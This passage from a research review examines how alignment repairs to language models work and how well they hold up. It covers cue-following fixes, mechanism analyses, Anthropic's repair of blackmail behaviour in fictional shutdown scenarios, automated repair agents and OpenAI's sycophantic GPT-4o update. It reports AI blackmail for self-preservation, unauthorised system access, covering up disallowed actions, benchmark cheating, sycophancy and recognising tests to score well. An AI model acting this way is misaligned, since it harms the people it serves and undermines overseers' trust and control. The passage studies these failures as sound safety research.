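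RMCT on Llama is the clear exception, with a reduction of 61.5% even at the end of the prompt. The comparison can't show why, because RMCT also trained more parts of the model than the other methods did. RMCT's results on Gemma again depend heavily on the letter D. When the researchers counted every wrong answer as following the cue, and left out questions whose correct answer was the model's favourite letter, the reduction on Gemma was 18% just after the options and 10% at the end. On Llama, the reductions under the same stricter count were 63% and 51%.

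Varying the position of the cues in training made BCT more effective against cues at the end of the prompt. Training with cues at all four positions removed 93% of their effect there on Gemma and 55% on Llama, although on Llama the reduction for cues before the question fell from 72% to 38%. Another version of BCT kept every training cue at the front and still removed 85% of the effect at the end on Gemma. It trained only on the answers, not on the prompt text, and used a learning rate ten times higher, so BCT's weak results in the main comparison may partly reflect its settings. Neither version was selective.

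### Resetting the heads that carry the cue

Behavioural tests cannot show whether a repair has removed the mechanism behind a fault. To find that mechanism, Gupta and colleagues used activation patching, the overwriting technique that Irpan and colleagues applied to whole layers. At the point where the answer begins, they reset the outputs of individual attention heads to their values without the cue and checked whether the correct answer returned. In three models, resetting eight heads reversed 69% to 92% of the answer changes caused by four types of cue, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. Some of these heads, called readers, attend to the letter that the cue names, while others, called writers, pass much of the cue's effect on to the answer.

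The heads existed before any alignment training. Copying their weights from the pretrained model into the aligned one barely changed how often the aligned model followed cues. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing cues, was enough to make it follow cues in chat format.

The four-method comparison applied the same test to the repaired models, resetting seven known heads in Gemma and three in Llama. The table shows the percentage of remaining cue-induced errors that the resets corrected.

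| Model | Original | BCT | ACT | AttCT | RMCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 82 | 84 | 84 | 86 | 91 |
| Llama | 65 | 60 | 68 | 69 | 81 |

Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12% of the errors. If a repair had destroyed the cue-carrying heads, the remaining errors would have had to arise some other way, and resetting those heads would have corrected few of them. Most of the remaining errors involved held-out cues, which the repairs had helped least with. For the trained cue alone, resetting the cue-carrying heads still corrected 72% to 97% of errors, although some of those figures are based on very few errors.

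Patching examines only the errors that remain, so it doesn't show how the repair prevents the others. To find out, the researchers copied the repaired model's attention weights into the original model, one block of layers at a time, and measured how much of the repair each block reproduced. For example, if the repaired model resists 80% of the cues that used to cause errors and the mixed model resists 56%, the block reproduces 70% of the repair. The percentages below can add up to more than 100 because different blocks can prevent the same error.

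| Model and method | Earliest layers | Layers just before the heads | Layers with the heads | Later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 49 | 71 | 29 | 3 |
| Gemma, ACT | 49 | 51 | 38 | 2 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 60 | 60 | 18 | 0 |
| Llama, BCT | 71 | 72 | 28 | 25 |
| Llama, ACT | 73 | 70 | 11 | 8 |
| Llama, AttCT | 72 | 70 | 14 | 7 |

Most of the repair comes from layers before the cue-carrying heads, so training seems to have changed what reaches the heads more than the heads themselves. The test cannot locate RMCT's repair, which also changed weights outside the attention layers. In Gemma, some reader heads attended about 20% less to the trained cue on questions that ACT and AttCT had fixed, and at most 2% less on questions where the cue still worked. Across all questions, their attention to the cue fell by 11% to 14%, well short of the 30% the researchers had predicted.

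Gautam and colleagues concluded that BCT learns a different solution from methods that match internal states. The layer swap only partly supports this, because BCT resembled the other two methods on Gemma, but on Llama it relied more on later layers. The two findings need not conflict, since Gautam and colleagues compared directions in the model's activations rather than these heads.

### Mechanisms that survive preference training

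An earlier case shows in more detail how training can bypass a mechanism. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, an early and small language model, less toxic. They looked at the layers that process each token separately, whose output is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Here x is the model's internal state. Each vector v_i promotes certain words, and its partner k_i determines when v_i is active, through a function σ that is close to zero for most negative inputs. Some of these vectors promoted insults and obscenities.

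DPO lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but left the toxic vectors almost unchanged. Many tiny changes in earlier layers shifted x, which reduced x·k_i and made those vectors less active. Lee and colleagues brought the score back to 0.458 by adjusting a few vectors. As with ACT and AttCT, the training mostly changed what reached the mechanism.

The evidence from larger models is harder to interpret. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues that alignment training masks a sycophancy circuit without removing it. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B share the same pretrained weights, but sycophantic agreement fell from 39% in the first to 3.5% in the second. The number of top-ranked attention heads shared between sycophancy and judging false statements fell only from 57 to 51 out of 72. Pandey also used DPO to reduce sycophancy in two smaller models, by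 93% and 46%. After this training, a detector trained on sycophancy still recognised false statements about as well as before.

However, these heads mainly seem to detect that a statement is wrong. When Pandey silenced them in Gemma-2-2B, sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, so the model depended on them to resist the user. A good repair should keep such heads and make more use of them. Removing their signal raised sycophancy by 10.5 points in the older Llama and by 27 in the newer one, which suggests that the newer model relies on them more. Finding these heads after a repair is therefore not evidence that the fault remains.

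### Harmless fine-tuning afterwards

Developers often fine-tune a model again after repairing it. To test the effect, the researchers who compared the four methods trained each repaired model on 2,000 ordinary instruction examples and gave the original models the same training as a control. The table shows how often, in percent, the trained cue worked before and after this training.

| Earlier repair | Gemma, before | Gemma, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
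|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 58.9 | 55.5 | 69.9 |
| BCT | 11.6 | 18.5 | 35.0 | 49.2 |
| ACT | 24.1 | 33.0 | 23.6 | 43.4 |
| AttCT | 25.7 | 36.3 | 27.4 | 42.7 |
| RMCT | 9.1 | 19.9 | 4.2 | 19.2 |

Cue following rose in every model after the fine-tuning, including the originals. Most repaired models got worse by about as many points as the original did, so the fine-tuning seems to have increased cue following in general rather than specifically undoing the repairs. ACT on Llama may be an exception, with a rise of about 20 points against 14 for the original, but the difference could be due to chance. Even so, Llama repaired with RMCT followed wrong cues more than four times as often after the fine-tuning as before it. On held-out cues, models repaired with ACT and AttCT ended up worse than the original had been before the fine-tuning.

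Tang and Khanna found less erosion in their larger models. After 100 steps of training on honest answers to related questions, deception stayed near the level reached after repair, at 2.2% and 5.8%. This was an easier test because the new examples demonstrated honesty.

A repair can also weaken without any further training. In the four-method comparison, each repair was stored as a small set of added weights, which developers often merge into the main model before release. Merging at lower numerical precision changed the results by more than a preset tolerance in 48 of 51 repaired models. It weakened RMCT repairs in particular, probably because rounding erased some of their many small changes. Developers should therefore retest the model after merging.

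### Whether a suppressed mechanism is good enough

One could object that only behaviour matters, and that if a repaired model resists wrong cues wherever users put them, it matters little that the old heads still work. Removing those heads could also do harm, because they carry correct cues too. When Gupta and colleagues cut Gemma's attention to a suggested answer by 90%, wrong suggestions did 75% less harm, but correct ones gave 76% less help. In Llama, the reductions were 85% and 60%.

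The patching results also support the objection. RMCT on Llama held up best under new cues and positions, yet resetting the known heads corrected more of its remaining errors (81%) than it did for any other Llama repair. The survival of these heads is therefore weak evidence about whether a repair is a patch. An internal test would be more useful if it predicted which repaired models later fail, but checking that would require internal and behavioural measurements of many repaired models.

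But the objection depends on the behaviour holding, and here the behaviour often failed. Moving the cue was enough to defeat ACT and AttCT. Behavioural tests with correct cues, new cue types and new positions can show whether the behaviour holds, without knowledge of the model's internals. The same tests should be repeated after any later fine-tuning, with the original model as a control.

A surviving mechanism could matter most when someone deliberately retrains the model. Tang and Khanna found that a few steps of training on deceptive examples brought back most of the deception, and PACT held up little better than the BCT-style repair. Their internal tests suggest that the repaired models still detected the pressure and cancelled its effect in late layers, a change that is easy to reverse. Training against simulated attacks made the repair more durable but worsened context blindness. For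 QwQ with the BCT-style target, the share of reasoning that mentioned the user fell from 34% to 7%.

When a repaired model relearns a fault easily, the old mechanism may have returned, but a model might learn the fault just as quickly from scratch. Tang and Khanna therefore gave the original models the same deceptive training, after which the models gave in on only 44% and 31% of the questions on which they had previously resisted. This suggests that relearning is easier than learning, but the models may simply be harder to sway on those questions. Researchers could test this more cleanly by planting a fault and comparing the repaired model with a copy that never had it. The answer matters most for models with downloadable weights, which anyone can retrain. A company that keeps its weights private controls every later round of training and can repeat the behavioural tests after each one.

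## What developers report about repairs to their own models

Companies sometimes publish accounts of how they repaired their own language models. These repairs rarely begin with feature attribution, so the accounts offer little evidence on whether attribution leads to good repairs. They are more useful for judging whether training against a known failure generalizes to other situations.

A few studies by developers do use similar diagnostic methods. OpenAI applied attribution to a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. Its researchers looked for internal features that contributed more to bad answers than to good ones, then adjusted those features to check that the answers changed. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) edited prompts to explain unexpected behaviour, a form of sensitivity analysis. It used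 the results to evaluate explanations and to train models that predict the effect of such edits, not to repair the behaviour. The Gemini 2.5 Flash experiments, which turned matched prompts into training pairs, are a rare case of a developer going from a sensitivity test to a repair.

### Blackmail in fictional scenarios

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives the most detailed account of a repair. It covers cases in which a model working with tools takes a harmful action to reach its goal. In one fictional test scenario, the model reads company emails and learns that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's shorter version of the report, *Teaching Claude why*.

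Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame a gap in safety training, which at the time consisted mostly of chats without tools. They think Claude treated the unfamiliar scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acted like the AI characters in its pretraining data. A sensitivity test supports this. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called "Claude". It still misbehaved fairly often as "Claude", so the name accounts for only part of the problem.

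### Training on the test's own kind of scenario

To repair the model, the researchers first generated tens of thousands of scenarios resembling the test, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and kept about 10,000 responses in which the model behaved well. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on these responses. The table shows how often it misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

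| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| Scenarios like the test, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Same advice, without the final rewrite | about 3 million | 19% |

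Training on thousands of examples of the right action in nearly the same situation removed only a third of the misbehaviour. The researchers then generated new responses with an added instruction, such as to work openly within society's rules and leave final decisions to people, and deleted the instruction before training. These responses discussed the ethics of the situation more often, and training on them reduced misbehaviour to 3%. The scenarios were of the same kind in both cases, so the improvement came from the responses. Dataset size doesn't explain it either, since the researchers got similar results with exactly 8,000 examples in each dataset.

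The advice data were much less like the test. The user faced the dilemma instead of the AI, and the model only had to talk about it. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to expand automated defences that can act without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, because people who know the grid should decide that, and suggests faster ways to get approval. Three million tokens of such conversations worked about as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios like the test. (The report's introduction puts the resulting rate at zero, but its figures for the rewriting step imply about 1%.)

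In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to match the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, switching to advice reduced misbehaviour only from the untrained model's 22% to 19%.

### Results on a separate audit

The researchers also ran an automated audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the test had nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the test itself but did not improve the audit results, so that repair seems narrow. The model trained on advice had the best overall score. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test's own scenarios is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

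The developers believe the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. Reasoning clearly mattered on the original test, but it may not explain the audit results. The 85-million-token dataset apparently included ethical reasoning too, but did not improve those results. The advice data also differed from that dataset in who faced the dilemma, the use of tools and the final rewrite. Auditing a model trained on test-like scenarios with rewritten answers would help separate these explanations.

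The audit is also better evidence than the original test because the researchers used the test to compare many versions of their datasets. Even if the training examples look nothing like the test, choosing the dataset with the best test score makes that score too optimistic.

The test also counts only harmful actions, so it cannot detect the kind of overcaution seen in the over-refusal experiments on open models. In a later experiment, Anthropic measured actively admirable behaviour as well as misbehaviour, and models with better initial training kept their lead on both.

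### Documents and stories

That experiment used training data that resembled the test even less. Claude wrote blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other documents about its constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave well, none of which involved blackmail. The researchers trained a base model on this material, then on a small set of general chats so that it could hold a conversation. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% with a large collection that emphasised the stories. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table because they cover only blackmail and the model had not gone through Claude Sonnet 4's full training.

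This approach needs much more data than the advice did. An earlier mixture of over 300 million tokens lowered the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling as the researchers added more data. In another experiment, adding about 12,000 stories in which AI characters set boundaries and stayed calm under pressure cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure whether those themes mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

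The comparison model in the first story experiment was not trained on the documents. A model trained on the same amount of unrelated text would have been a better control. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the documents' content matters. Two models given identical alignment fine-tuning adopted different values depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand.

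The benefits also lasted through some later training. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of them with constitutional documents, then trained all four with reinforcement learning. The versions that started out better stayed ahead. But this later training was itself aimed at harmlessness, so it was an easier test than training on coding or other unrelated skills.

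In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the same user requests in reinforcement learning but added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that the model didn't need. Scores on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests then improved faster, even though none of the new training tasks required the model to act on its own. The researchers call the reduction in misbehaviour substantial in the report's introduction, but in the results section they describe the improvement as small but significant.

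After the training on documents, models were still somewhat sensitive to wording and gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. Claude Opus 4.5, a released model, had the same inconsistency. A model can therefore state what its constitution recommends without consistently giving it as its own view.

### Evidence from released models

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios like the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training. This fits the experimental results, but Anthropic also changed other training data, tasks and rewards between models. Without a version of Opus 4.5 that lacked only the new alignment data, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from those data. The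 report includes an example conversation and many of the prompts used to generate data, but outside researchers cannot repeat the training on Anthropic's private models.

Sonnet 4.5's good score may also be misleading. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) attributes it partly to the model recognising that it was being tested. Training on thousands of similar scenarios could make that recognition easier. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so reading its answers may not reveal the problem. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 that found such cases by translating the model's internal activations into text.

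Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 had perfect scores on the blackmail test. That summer, it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to security failures and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company's system cards, the reports it publishes on new models, had already described both problems. The incidents don't directly test an earlier repair, because the models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards and Anthropic doesn't link the incidents to a particular repair. They do show that a perfect blackmail score doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid harmful actions in other settings.

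In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also cites recent incidents, including attempts by AI systems to cover up disallowed actions, as a reason to investigate what drives a model's decisions. Lindsey is less optimistic than Kutasov and colleagues, but the two assessments are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues highlight the best of many datasets they tried, while Lindsey describes what often happens.

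### Repairs designed by AI

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a more systematic test on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for repairs to one failure at a time. They proposed training methods and data, fine-tuned a model, tested it and tried again. Chen, Wen and Kirchner then tested the best repairs on benchmarks the agents had not seen, in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on larger models.

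Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) measures a repair by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closes. A repair that raises a model's score from 60 to 86 out of 100, for example, closes 65% of the gap. The agents closed between 26% and 96%, depending on the failure. The best repairs also worked on the unseen benchmarks, in the simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach similar to BCT.

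These results are stronger than a good score on the original test, but the repairs still addressed failures that researchers already knew how to measure. The agents also had an incentive to exploit the benchmarks, and a monitor flagged attempted cheating in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. Anthropic checked only a limited set of abilities for damage and did not test whether the repairs survived extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

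The same study makes a rare comparison with a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 searched for a way to repair an early version of Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best method used just over 2,000 examples and closed 65% of the gap, while the released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. The small difference is impressive, but the 65% is probably too high if the search used the same benchmarks as the final comparison. The released model's training also had to cover many goals that the benchmarks don't measure.

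### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, despite testing it first. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing changes one at a time can miss their combined effect, much as masking one of two identical passages can fail to show that a model relies on what they say.

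Before release, OpenAI ran its usual behaviour tests and gave the new version to a small number of users. The test results looked good and the users seemed to like the model. But user approval was also part of the training reward, so a model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with users could do well in both the tests and the user trial. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of its release tests specifically measured sycophancy.

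OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on 25 April 2025. Two days later it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and said it planned to refine its training methods and system prompts to reduce it. It later said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch.

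OpenAI restored the old model instead of repairing the faulty update, so the case is not evidence that fine-tuning can fix sycophancy. OpenAI said editing the system prompt had reduced much of the harm, but its detailed account includes no sycophancy scores for the update, the edited prompt or the restored model.
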